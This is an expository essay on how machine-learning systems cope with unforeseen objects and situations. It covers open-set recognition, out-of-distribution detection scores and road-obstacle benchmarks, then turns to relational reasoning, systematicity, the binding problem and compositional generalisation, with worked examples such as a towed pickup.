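Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of waterbirds on water and 40% of those on land. If 95% of the training pictures show water, its overall error rate is 3.9%, but it rises to 38.1% in a place where 95% of the birds are on land. A network with error rates of 6% and 10% would do slightly worse in training, at 6.2%. But its error rate could not exceed 10% on any mixture of the two groups, provided the rate within each group stayed the same, because an average can't exceed its largest component. The method therefore relies on new data being a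 different mixture of the training groups, whereas an object of a new kind belongs to a group with no training examples.

Dietterich's 2017 article describes a related idea for planning under uncertainty, conditional value at risk, which judges a plan by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Chow and colleagues proved that choosing the best plan by this measure is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can multiply the probabilities of events, within a limit. For the worst 10%, the multipliers along any course of events can have a product of at most ten. Such a plan is robust to a model that underestimates a danger. But multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, so the adversary can't introduce events that the model treats as impossible.

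Another approach is to collect data from several environments and keep only the features that predict the label equally well in all of them. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in one collection appear against water, but only 70% in another. The background is a better cue in the first collection than in the second, while webbed feet may be equally reliable in both. Engineers look for an encoding Φ such that P(y|Φ(x)) is the same in every training environment, hoping that this probability will also stay the same elsewhere. In Dietterich's causal version, the hope is that predictions carry over to new situations as long as the causal variables are the same.

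This can remove shortcuts if the shortcuts differ between training environments and the remaining features stay linked to the same labels. But no such link exists for a Onewheel, and the method, like ordinary supervised training, may also discard features that would help to describe one.

These remedies could still help with familiar objects in strange positions. For example, augmentation or more varied environments might help a classifier correctly label a pickup that faces backwards. But the correct label alone wouldn't have been enough to predict the pickup's motion in Phoenix.

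### Leaving room for the unknown

Instead of training a network to give the right known label under more conditions, engineers can allow it to give none. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalised this task. In open-set recognition, a system must either assign an input to one of its known classes or reject it as unknown. They measure how open a problem is with this formula:

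openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If a classifier trains on 54 species, has to identify the same 54 and encounters no others, the openness is 0%. If it encounters all of the roughly 1,200 freshwater insect species in the United States, the openness is 1 − √(108/1,254), or about 71%.

Scheirer and colleagues blame the failures of ordinary classifiers on "open space", the part of the input space far from any training example. A classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a single flat boundary labels everything on one side "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data. If a raccoon falls on that side, it becomes a dog. They define open-space risk as the share of the positively labelled space that is open:

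R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier labels x "dog" and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space that the classifier labels "dog", and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of dogs.

For example, suppose the classifier uses a single measurement from 0 to 100. The training dogs lie between 40 and 50, the other animals lie at 30 or below, and the boundary is midway between them, at 35. The classifier then labels everything from 35 to 100 a "dog", a stretch of 65 units. If we count anything more than five units outside the dogs' range as open space, the 45 units above 55 are open, and the risk is 45/65, or 69%. Adding a second boundary at 60 shrinks the "dog" stretch to 25 units, of which five are open, and the risk falls to 20%.

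Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine adds a second boundary of this kind and adjusts both to minimise R_O(f) + λR(f), where R(f) is the empirical risk and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the classifier could keep its open-space risk low by rejecting most real dogs.

But open-space risk measures volume, not the chance that something unknown will turn up there. An unknown animal that measures 45 adds nothing to the risk, but the classifier will still call it a dog. How much this matters depends on where new objects fall. Scheirer (2024), in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, says that known and novel data are typically far apart. Dietterich's 2024 talk shows a different pattern in the features of a network trained on six of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. Training pulled the six known kinds outwards into clusters. Most pictures of the other four kinds stayed near the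 centre, but some landed inside the known clusters, where no boundary around those clusters could exclude them.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of flagging inputs that differ from the training data. A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random unknown input gets a more anomalous score than a random known one. Guessing gives 50%. Dietterich reports the following results for a network trained on 80 of the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100, with the other 20 as unknowns.

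| Score | Sign of an unknown object | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax confidence | No label gets high confidence | 67% |
| Entropy | Confidence is spread over many labels | 68% |
| Highest raw score | No label scores highly before the softmax | 72% |
| Isolation forest | Features are easy to separate from those seen in training | 51% |
| Local outlier factor | Features lie in a sparser region than their neighbours | 44% |

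A threshold on the highest raw score can separate a fair match from a picture that matches every label badly. Softmax confidence can miss this difference because it depends only on the gaps between scores. The poor results for the last two methods in the table are consistent with the finding that unknown objects often lie among the known ones.

Reconstruction quality can also serve as a score. In the early 1990s, a network in the self-driving van NavLab predicted both the steering angle and its own input image. A poor predicted image was a sign not to trust the steering angle. Dietterich says that very few people can get this to work with modern deep networks, which tend to learn general image compression and so reconstruct unfamiliar images well too.

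Detection becomes easier if the system can wait for more inputs. Change-point detection checks whether the latest k inputs differ from the k before them. This could suit a stream survey in which a new species gradually becomes common, but a car may meet an unforeseen object only once and have seconds to respond.

Many scores measure how uncertain a classifier is. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, object that "uncertain is not unknown, and unknowns need not appear to be uncertain". A distant shape that could be a car or a van is uncertain, although both classes are known. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists other sources of difficulty with known classes, including unreliable labels and regions with little training data. Conversely, a classifier that wasn't trained on raccoons can very confidently label one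 a dog if it lies far from the decision boundary on the dog side.

Boult and colleagues also reject the old approach of training with an extra "garbage" class. Such a class can only contain examples that someone thought to collect, and the next unknown object may look nothing like them. They accept that open-set algorithms provably limit the risk from unknown classes, but still consider them inadequate, especially for deep networks.

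### Missing features and new features

Dietterich and Guyer explain the relative success of the highest raw score with the familiarity hypothesis. A network learns features that respond to useful patterns in its training pictures, and the score for each label is a weighted sum of their activations. A new kind of object tends to activate fewer of these features, so all its scores are low. According to the hypothesis, the detector responds to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A detector trained on other animals would flag an elephant because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features it learned from them, not because the trunk and tusks are new.

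To test this, they blurred the object in each picture and left the background sharp, which revealed the features that depended on the object. They measured how much each type of feature contributed to the highest raw scores of unknown objects. As the hypothesis predicts, most of each score came from features that an object's presence activates and that count in favour of a label. Dietterich reports similar results for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

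He points out that such a detector will ignore the wings on a winged elephant. Suppose the elephant score gets 3 points for a trunk, 2 for tusks, 2 for large ears and 1 for wrinkled grey skin, and the detector flags anything that scores below 5 as new. An ordinary elephant scores 8. A winged elephant also scores 8 if the network has no feature for wings. Even if the network learned such a feature from birds, and wings count 1 point against "elephant", the winged elephant scores 7 and is not flagged. An ordinary elephant with its trunk and tusks hidden behind a wall scores only 3, so the detector flags it as new.

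A familiar object can also mask an unfamiliar one beside it. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) shows a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea. A standard network trained on dogs but not sharks was 52.9% confident in its answer because it focused on the dog. Someone riding a Onewheel could cause the same problem on a road. The rider has all the features of a pedestrian, so the detector may not flag the board that makes the "pedestrian" move so fast.

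One response is to score the novelty of each object separately. The software company Kitware (2024) describes a system in which a general detector finds the objects in a picture and a second model then scores each one. This would help with the shark, as long as the detector finds it, but not with the elephant's wings, which belong to the same object as the familiar trunk.

Dietterich concludes that detecting true novelty requires distances between feature vectors, or a model of how features occur together. This isn't enough, since the isolation forest and the local outlier factor did no better than guessing in his own results. The features also have to improve, so he suggests training on all the data engineers can find, plus augmented and synthetic pictures. A Onewheel would still be novel to such a network, but the network should have features that distinguish it from all known objects.

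### Categories close to the known ones

Recent results depend heavily on how much the unknown objects resemble the known ones. Dai and colleagues compared ten methods for detecting unknown objects, using networks that classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The unknown objects came from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures from 980 closely related categories, and from more distant sets such as iNaturalist, a collection of wild species. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the pictures of known objects.

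On iNaturalist, their own method reached an AUROC of 97.5% and wrongly accepted 10% of the unknown pictures. On SSB-hard, the best AUROC by any method was 76.2%, and every method wrongly accepted at least 76.8% of the unknowns. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem the "familiarity trap": the more a new category resembles a known one, the more confidently a network tends to confuse the two.

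A stricter threshold would catch more unknown objects but also reject more familiar ones. An experiment in Dietterich's 2017 article trained a detector on the letters A and B and tested whether it could flag the other 24 as new. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, the detector had to reject half of the As and Bs.

When unknown objects are rare, false alarms can far outnumber genuine ones. Suppose one object in 1,000 is unknown, and a detector accepts 95% of known objects and 77% of unknown ones. Among 100,000 objects, it will flag 23 of the 100 unknown objects and 4,995 of the known ones, so only about one alarm in 220 will be genuine. Even if it caught 90% of the unknown objects, as on iNaturalist, the proportion would be one in 57.

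Dai and colleagues then made the test more realistic by adding blurred, noisy and artistic pictures of the known categories, which a detector should accept. With one network, their method's AUROC on SSB-hard fell from 73.2% to 58.0%. A rival method stayed at about 73% with that network but fell from 76.2% to 54.9% with the other. Most of the detectors evidently respond to covariate shift, such as a dog appearing in a sketch instead of a photograph, as well as to new categories.

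Detectors that use vision-language models do better. In a comparison in *ClusterMine* (2025), the leading method reached an AUROC of 86.0% on a set of close categories and 95.9% on NINCOv2, a hand-picked set with almost no overlap with the known categories. These figures may overstate how well the detectors handle unforeseen objects, because a model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures has probably seen many of the categories that count as "unknown" only because they are missing from the label list. *ClusterMine* also estimates that Places, another common test set, overlaps with the known categories by about 60%, so a detector can score well there by rejecting familiar things.

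### Obstacles without names

Drivers have to avoid a solid object in their lane whether or not they can name it. Researchers have therefore built detectors that mark everything unfamiliar in a road scene, pixel by pixel, and these have improved a great deal. They can be compared by average precision, which is high when a detector marks most of the unfamiliar pixels with few false alarms, and is 100% at best. On the Lost & Found part of the Fishyscapes benchmark, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 40.3% for the highest softmax confidence and 70.6% for a method from 2023.

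Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, describe one of the strongest current systems. Two large networks, which had already trained on unlabelled pictures, turn each patch of the scene into a feature vector z. For each of 19 known classes, such as road and car, the system learns a density p(z|y), which measures how typical z is of that class. It then adds up the densities, weighted by how common each class is:

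p(z) = p(z|road) × P(road) + p(z|car) × P(car) + …

A patch with a low p(z) is unlike anything known. The system then outlines objects with SAM3, a model that can do this without classifying them, and averages the scores within each outline. Finally, it prompts SAM3 to find five kinds of background, including road and sky, and cancels any alarms there. This step removes false alarms from things like a drawing on the road, but it would also hide a real obstacle that SAM3 mistook for road.

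On ObstacleTrack, a benchmark of small obstacles on the road, SAFe achieved an average precision of 95.5%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the obstacle pixels, it wrongly flagged 0.04% of the other pixels. After training on a different collection of street scenes, it achieved an average precision of 85.8% and 93.8% on the obstacles in two subsets of ISSU, a larger benchmark.

ISSU's other test, for road anomalies, was much harder. SAFe scored 28.7% and 32.1% after training on the other collection, and 54.2% and 58.8% after training on ISSU's own scenes. When set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, it also flagged 17 to 20% of the normal ones. Separating one unfamiliar object from another was difficult too. On OoDIS, a benchmark that scores whole objects instead of pixels, average precision ranged from 17.7% to 41.7%, which was still better than earlier methods.

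SAFe also offers some support for Dietterich's view that better features are the key. Delić and colleagues applied the same density method to two versions of one network design. Average precision was 51.9% with features from ordinary supervised training on ImageNet and 68.7% with features from large-scale training without labels. The versions differed in both the amount of data and the training method, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

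Speed is a practical obstacle. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per picture on a professional graphics card, mostly because of the outlining step. That is longer than the 5.6 seconds between the sensors first detecting the woman in Tempe and the impact.

### After the alarm

Even a system that detected every unfamiliar object instantly and without error would leave much of the problem unsolved. In 2018, Uber's software could already locate an object and label it "other", but it made no useful prediction of where an object with that label was going.

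Scheirer concluded from a research programme on novelty run by the US defence agency DARPA that novelty detection is "Not inherently useful by itself". A system also has to characterise what it has found, partly so that it can tell which novelties matter. A plastic bag and a lump of concrete might get the same anomaly score, but only the concrete would damage a car.

Liu and colleagues define characterisation as describing the new object in terms of the system's existing knowledge. For a car, this might include whether the object is on the road, whether it is moving and in which direction. The description can also compare the object to something familiar. If it looks like a pig, the car can predict that it will behave like one. Liu and colleagues note that characterisation requires a great deal of prior knowledge about the world. An anomaly score doesn't contain that knowledge. Deciding how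 the car should respond to the object is a separate problem.

Benchmarks give researchers little reason to work on such descriptions. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that RoadAnomaly covers seven main kinds of anomaly, including animals and unknown types of vehicle, but puts them all in a single category. A detector can therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing a cow from a strange vehicle, although they move very differently.

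SAFe also groups unknown objects with similar features. On the PANIC benchmark, it seldom grouped different kinds of object together, but it often split one kind into several groups. The groups can show that two unknown objects are probably of the same kind, but not whether that kind of object is heavy, alive or about to move.

Some unforeseen events involve only familiar objects. Scheirer stresses that new activities and interactions, as well as new objects, cause trouble. In Phoenix, a detector that checked each object separately could have found a tow truck and a pickup, both familiar, and raised no alarm.

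Dai and colleagues' method considers combinations of objects, not just single ones. It divides a picture into slots, which are vectors that ideally stand for one object each, predicts a label for each slot, and checks whether that combination of labels occurred in training. For the dog and the shark, adding up the slots' predictions lowered the network's confidence from 52.9% to 20.8%. However, the slots don't always match real objects. In a picture of a kelpie, a breed of dog, some slots covered the background and produced the labels "slug" and "stick insect".

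Even with perfect slots, the method would record only which labels occur together and how often. A tow truck and a pickup produce the same list whether one is pulling the other or they are parked side by side.

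## What would reasoning over objects and relationships have to provide?

Software that misses the relation between a tow truck and a pickup can badly mispredict where the pickup will go. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large the error can be.

### Predicting the path of a towed pickup

Suppose a pickup faces west while a truck tows it backwards, as in Phoenix, towards the east at 10 metres per second (m/s). Let the pickup's current position be 0 and count metres to the east as positive. A predictor that uses heading alone assumes that vehicles travel the way they face. If it has the right speed, its prediction for two seconds later is:

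0 − 10 × 2 = −20

The predicted position is 20 m to the west, but the pickup will be 20 m to the east, so the prediction is wrong by 40 m.

Now suppose the predictor can represent the relation "A tows B" and has a rule that B moves at the same velocity as A on a straight road.

position of B after t seconds = position of B now + velocity of A × t

With the truck as A and the pickup as B, this gives 0 + 10 × 2 = 20, which is correct. The rule doesn't use the pickup's heading, so it no longer matters that the pickup faces backwards.

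The rule doesn't depend on what kind of object B is either. Suppose the truck is pulling a grain auger, a long wheeled tube for lifting grain, and the software has no label for it. If the software can locate the auger and recognise that the truck is towing it, the same sum puts it 20 m to the east. But the rule can't predict how far the tube will swing out on a bend.

A predictor could also predict the pickup's position correctly without representing the towing. If it ignored the heading and extrapolated from the pickup's last few positions, it would also predict 20 m east. The relation becomes more useful when the motion is about to change. If the truck brakes at 5 m/s², it stops after two seconds, having travelled 10 × 2 − ½ × 5 × 2² = 10 m. Software that represents the towing can predict from the truck's braking that the pickup will stop after 10 m too, while software that extrapolates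 the pickup's past motion will predict 20 m until the pickup has visibly slowed.

### Eight requirements and how to test them

The sum is trivial, but the software needs several other abilities before it can calculate it. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), a long survey, describes most of these abilities. The last two in the table come mainly from research on novelty. The tests apply all eight to road traffic.

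| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Pick out an object without naming it | Outline two touching objects of unknown kinds as two objects, and still know which is which after they pass behind a wall |
| Describe it by parts, properties and possible uses | From one picture of an unfamiliar vehicle, identify what it rolls on, what steers it and where a rider could stand |
| Bind properties to the right object | Tell a red car beside a white van from a white car beside a red van |
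| Represent relations whose roles accept new objects | Tell "A tows B" from "B tows A" for pairs of vehicles that never appeared together in training |
| Apply rules of behaviour to whatever fills a role | Predict the path of a towed object of unknown kind |
| Cope with any number of objects | After training on two or three vehicles, predict how a chain of five will move |
| Report when the vocabulary does not fit | With only the relations "tows" and "follows", answer "neither" when one car pushes another, but not in ordinary scenes |
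| Add new primitives | Learn "pushes" from a few examples, apply it to other vehicles, and still recognise towing |

Picking out an unnamed object is difficult, but people can do it. Greff and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two leaf-tailed geckos on a branch. People who have never seen this species still see two animals, even though the geckos' skin looks like bark and part of the larger one is hidden. The survey suggests that an object is something whose parts help to predict one another. If a balloon is half hidden, we can guess the hidden half from the visible half, but we can't guess from the forest behind it that there is a balloon. The system also has to keep track of an object's identity, as a person does when following one of three identical cups in a shell game. Uber's 2018 software failed an easier version of this test, because it treated the woman in Tempe as a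 new object whenever her label changed.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a strange vehicle with two wheels joined by a platform, which supports a post that holds the handlebars. Someone can describe this vehicle using parts and relations they know from scooters, motorcycles and unicycles. An object's possible uses are less visible than its parts and depend on the task. In an example from *Projection* (Guerin, 2021), a robot without a hammer treats the broad base of a frying pan as a hammer head.

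Some benchmarks already test whether models can apply relations to new objects. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) describes SQOOP, a set of yes-or-no questions about how two objects are placed in a picture. Models train on only some pairs of objects and then answer questions about all pairs. ReaSCAN, which uses instructions for moving around a grid, similarly tests models on objects and relations that did not occur together in training.

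The rules have to allow the right inferences for each relation. If a star is heavier than a circle and the circle is heavier than a square, the star is heavier than the square. But if A tows B and B tows C, A doesn't tow C, although C still moves with A. Other rules concern goals instead of forces. Lake and colleagues describe someone who blocks another person's way to a box. This looks like hindrance, but it may be protection if the box contains something harmful that the other person doesn't know about. A rule that links blocking with hostility would need a growing list of exceptions, whereas a system that represents goals and beliefs could interpret both cases correctly.

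A system can handle any number of objects without representing them all at once. Greff and colleagues note that human working memory holds only about three to nine objects, and think that a few may be enough for a machine too. But the rules the system applies to objects shouldn't depend on how many there are. In Lake and colleagues' example, a network that had really learned the mechanics of balls bouncing in a box would also handle more balls, other shapes and a tilted box.

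Liu and colleagues propose a default response for when no description fits. For a self-driving car, the default is to slow down as soon as possible. The car can only use it if the software detects that its description has failed. If the software reports failures too readily, the car will keep slowing down in normal traffic, so the test has to include ordinary scenes.

### The argument from systematicity

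Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* gives the classic argument that abilities like these depend on a certain kind of internal structure. It is an argument about minds, and it has five premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
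3. To have a thought is to be in a state that represents something, so the two abilities must go together because the two representations are related.
4. The only good explanation is that both representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means roughly the same in both.
5. The representations in a neural network don't in general have such parts. A connection between two units means only that one affects the other, and a network can have a unit for "John loves the girl" but none for "the girl loves John".

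They conclude that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thoughts, although a neural network could run a system of symbols.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined learning English from an enormous phrase book. You could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. The evidence for animals was weaker, and they accepted that the question was empirical. But they were prepared to bet that an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some of their opponents denied that thought has these regularities at all.

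The fourth premise has a gap. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Kenneth Aizawa's objection that a system can build its representations from parts without being systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, show how to construct such a system. For example, a system might represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but have a rule that only Ann can do the introducing, so it can't represent "Bill introduced Ann to Claire" although it has all the parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that someone has to add this restriction on purpose, so symbolic systems are still systematic by default. But engineers do add such restrictions. Software that lets only tow trucks fill the towing role has parts, roles and rules, and will still fail when a farm tractor pulls a car.

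It can also be hard to tell from behaviour whether a system has the structure. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, there are 100 possible sentences. One speaker has learned the 20 words and how to combine them, and another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand every sentence. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by the philosopher Gareth Evans that distinguishes them by teaching both a new name in one sentence. The first speaker can then understand the name with the other nine predicates, while the second has only learned a 101st sentence. The last test in the table similarly checks whether a system can use a new relation with objects that did not appear in the examples.

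*Systematicity redux* presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma for those who think the mind is a neural network. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by having the network run a system of symbols, they haven't offered an alternative to symbols. This dilemma matters in psychology, but an engineer could happily accept a network that handles towing correctly because it has come to run a system of symbols.

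### The binding problem

The fifth premise raises a technical question: how could a network represent an arrangement of parts? Binding means keeping track of which properties and roles belong to which object, and Greff and colleagues show how a simple network can fail at it. Suppose the network has four units, for red, green, apple and pear, and each is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. It represents two fruits by adding their features:

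red apple + green pear = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

green apple + red pear = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The results are identical, so no later stage of the network can distinguish the two scenes. A separate unit for each combination, such as "red apple", would remove the ambiguity. But the network would then have no common format for comparing a red apple with a red pear, and what it learned about one wouldn't carry over to the other.

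Relations cause the same problem. Suppose the network has units for "A is towing", "B is being towed", and so on. If A tows B while C tows D, the active units are the same as if A tows D while C tows B. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this point with two couples who love and hate each other. They added that a network with a separate primitive for every complete relationship would need about as many primitives as a language has sentences.

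The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product, which binds each object to its role by multiplication. Suppose the vector for the truck is (1, 2) and the vector for the pickup is (3, 1). The towing role is (1, 0) and the towed role is (0, 1). Multiplying each number in an object's vector by each number in its role's vector gives a small grid, and adding the grids represents the whole relation:

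truck tows pickup:  top row 1, 3;  bottom row 2, 1

pickup tows truck:  top row 3, 1;  bottom row 1, 2

Adding the two object vectors without roles would give (4, 3) in both cases, whereas the grids differ. Multiplying the first grid by the towed role, (0, 1), recovers the pickup, (3, 1). The method works with any object vector of the same format, so the grain auger could replace the pickup. A scene with two tow trucks would need a further level of binding to record which truck is towing which vehicle.

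Networks can therefore represent structured relations, but in this case a designer supplied the structure. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky himself agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in networks. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) similarly accepts the proof that networks can behave compositionally, but argues that this isn't straightforward for them, so we should expect them to have some difficulty with it.

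Greff and colleagues make the stronger claim that the underlying cause of networks' poor generalisation is that they cannot route information differently for each scene. An ordinary network's design and trained weights largely fix how information flows. To reuse the towing rule, the network would have to route information one way for a truck and a pickup and another way for a tractor and an auger. Greff and colleagues would rather build such routing into networks than attach a network to a separate symbolic program, partly because building it in needs less engineering for each task.

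The survey shows that binding failures could explain many errors, but not that they are the main cause. A network with perfect binding could still learn to rely on backgrounds, or see too few examples of towing to learn the rule. In *Compositional Visual Reasoning and Generalization with Neural Networks*, Stanić (2024) more cautiously calls the role of binding a hypothesis. He also suggests that a language model could avoid the problem by splitting a task into steps and using a separate visual tool for each.

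### Built in or learned?

Lake and colleagues started from how quickly people learn. In the 1983 video game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A well-known 2015 network played for about 924 hours and still reached less than 10% of a professional gamer's score. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play and matched or beat the professional after 15 to 20 minutes of practice.

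Those scores are out of date. Even in 2016, newer networks had reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, although they needed a great deal of play. People's ability to switch goals is a better argument than the scores. A person who knows Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to finish each level at the last possible moment. The 2015 network would have needed retraining for each new goal. Lake and colleagues think people can switch goals because they build a model of the game from objects, causes and goals, and can use it for any purpose.

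The comparison was arguably unfair, since the people had years of experience with moving objects and other games, and the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that machines need rich prior knowledge too. They left open whether engineers should build that knowledge in or machines should learn it.

In 2023 Lake tried the second route himself. He and Marco Baroni trained a standard network on many miniature languages. In one, "fep" might stand for a disc of a certain colour, and "blicket" might mean that the disc before it appears three times. For each language, the network saw a few examples in which one of the colour words appeared only on its own, and then had to interpret that word in a combination. Practice with many languages was meant to teach the network how to combine words in general. Lake and Baroni argued that the network matched people's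 systematicity.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same approach and disagree. The network did poorly on rules even slightly different from those in its training, and was inconsistent on many problems of the kind it had trained on. This is strong evidence against that training scheme but weaker evidence about learning in general, because the languages were tiny, with four colour words and three rules each. Russin and colleagues suggest that training a large language model on ordinary text gives it similar but far more varied practice in combining things.

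### Elements that recombination can't supply

Even a perfectly systematic system can only recombine the parts it already has. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged this limit when they wrote that systematicity belongs to a language's grammar and not to its vocabulary, which we learn more or less word by word. Knowing that "cat" refers to cats doesn't help anyone understand "deciduous conifer". But the limit depends on which words a person already knows. Someone who knows "deciduous" and "conifer" separately can work out that the new combination means a conifer that sheds its leaves.

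Comparing descriptions is a practical way to tell the two cases apart. A scene is a new combination if the system can describe it in its existing terms well enough to predict what will happen. If two scenes call for different predictions but get the same description, the system lacks a primitive. For example, suppose a scrapyard crane lifts cars with an electromagnet, and its software can represent only the relations "touches", "supports" and "is hooked to". When the magnet rests on a car's roof, the description is "the magnet touches the car" whether the current is on or off. But when the crane rises, the car rises with it only if the current is on. No combination of the three relations can express this difference. Software with the relation "attracts" might not be able to detect whether the current was on, but it could at least represent both possibilities.

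The best reply to this objection is that most new things on a road are less strange than a magnet. The two-wheeled vehicle and the grain auger are new as wholes, but their parts and movements are familiar. As with the twig, finer primitives reduce the problem without removing it, and the last two requirements in the table are for the cases that remain. People need those abilities too. Lake and colleagues report that young infants expect objects not to act on each other at a distance, but children later learn about magnets.

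### Parts that change with their context

Another objection is that the meanings of words don't simply add up to the meaning of a phrase. Smolensky pointed out that "coffee" seems to contribute something different to "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee". Idioms are an extreme case, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding that "kicked the bucket" means "died".

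Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that idioms are exceptions, and that many apparent changes of meaning follow a rule. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves you refreshed, but in both cases "good" means that the thing satisfies our interest in things of that kind. They also argued that reasoning would fail if meanings really shifted. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

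The reply works better for logic than for towing, because the rule that B moves with A assumes a rigid connection. If the truck pulls the pickup with a rope and brakes to a stop after 10 m, the pickup will keep rolling unless someone brakes it, and may hit the truck. A designer can handle this the way Fodor and Pylyshyn handled "good", by making the context part of the rule. The relation becomes "A tows B with C", and the rule for a rope limits only how far apart A and B can get. But the rope might snap or the road might be icy, and nobody can list every condition, as Dietterich's example of the potato in the tail pipe shows. The rules can still provide good default predictions if the system treats them as uncertain.

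Tests should therefore include exceptions. Sinha and colleagues describe a test for overgeneralisation, which checks whether a model applies a rule to cases that don't follow it, such as translating an idiom word for word. They note that researchers use this test much less than tests of new combinations. A system could do very well on new pairs of towed vehicles and still apply the rigid-bar rule to every rope.

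### Choosing the wrong vocabulary

The designer may also have picked the wrong objects and relations. Greff and colleagues argue that no single division of a scene into objects is right for every purpose. Someone moving a stack of chairs should treat it as one object, someone counting the chairs should treat each as an object, and someone repairing a chair may need to consider its parts. A driver can treat a truck and its trailer as one object when judging whether there is room to overtake, and as two when worried that the trailer will swing out.

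The best answer is to let the system change its description when its predictions fail. Greff and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The old man the boat". Most readers first take "the old man" as a unit, find that the sentence has no verb, and regroup the words so that "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. Guerin similarly argues that a system should search through several ways of fitting its concepts to what it sees, since there may be no single correct one. Under both proposals, the system needs alternatives and enough time to search through them.

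A wrong description can also make correct predictions for a long time. Suppose a truck is towing a car that faces forwards, and the software describes the scene as "the car follows the truck". At a steady 10 m/s, this description and the correct one both predict that the car will be 20 m further on after two seconds, so the car's motion doesn't reveal the error. But the wrong description also implies that another vehicle can safely move into the gap, when there is a bar or rope in the way.

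## When can a new arrangement be predicted from familiar ones?

Many rules can fit the familiar arrangements equally well but give different predictions for a new one. Mistaking towing for following is one example. Several groups have worked out what a system would have to assume for the familiar arrangements to determine the correct prediction.

### Adding up contributions

The easiest case is a sum. Suppose a toy shop sells red spheres for £5, red cubes for £8 and blue spheres for £7, and each price is one amount for the colour plus one amount for the shape. Changing a sphere into a cube then adds £3 whatever its colour, so a blue cube costs:

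7 + (8 − 5) = 10

The customer doesn't need to know how the £5 for a red sphere divides between "red" and "sphere", because a split of £2 and £3 gives the same answer as a split of £1 and £4.

Now suppose blue cubes are hard to make, and the shop charges £4 extra for them. The price has a third term that depends on the colour and the shape together:

price = amount for colour + amount for shape + amount for this pair

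With the extra charge, a blue cube now costs £14, but the calculation still gives £10. The other three prices are the same with or without the charge, so even someone who knows them exactly can't infer it from them.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) proves that kernel models are limited in this way. These models predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity. If the inputs have a compositional structure, the model's prediction for a new pair is just the sum of one value per component, without the pair-specific value it can add for a familiar pair. With three components, the model can still use any pairs it saw in training. For example, if it had learned the extra charge for blue cubes from wooden ones, it could apply that charge to blue plastic cubes.

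Some interactions disappear if we measure the outcome differently. Without friction, accelerating a 1,000 kg trailer at 1 m/s² takes 1,000 newtons. A 3,000 kg trailer takes 3,000 newtons at the same rate, and the lighter trailer takes 2,000 newtons at 2 m/s². For the heavier trailer at 2 m/s², the additive calculation gives 3,000 + 2,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 newtons, but the right answer is 6,000. Force is mass times acceleration, and logarithms turn products into sums, so doing the same calculation with the logarithms of the forces gives the right answer, equivalent to 3,000 × 2,000 / 1,000 = 6,000. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) point out that their results for sums extend to such cases, provided we know which transformation to use.

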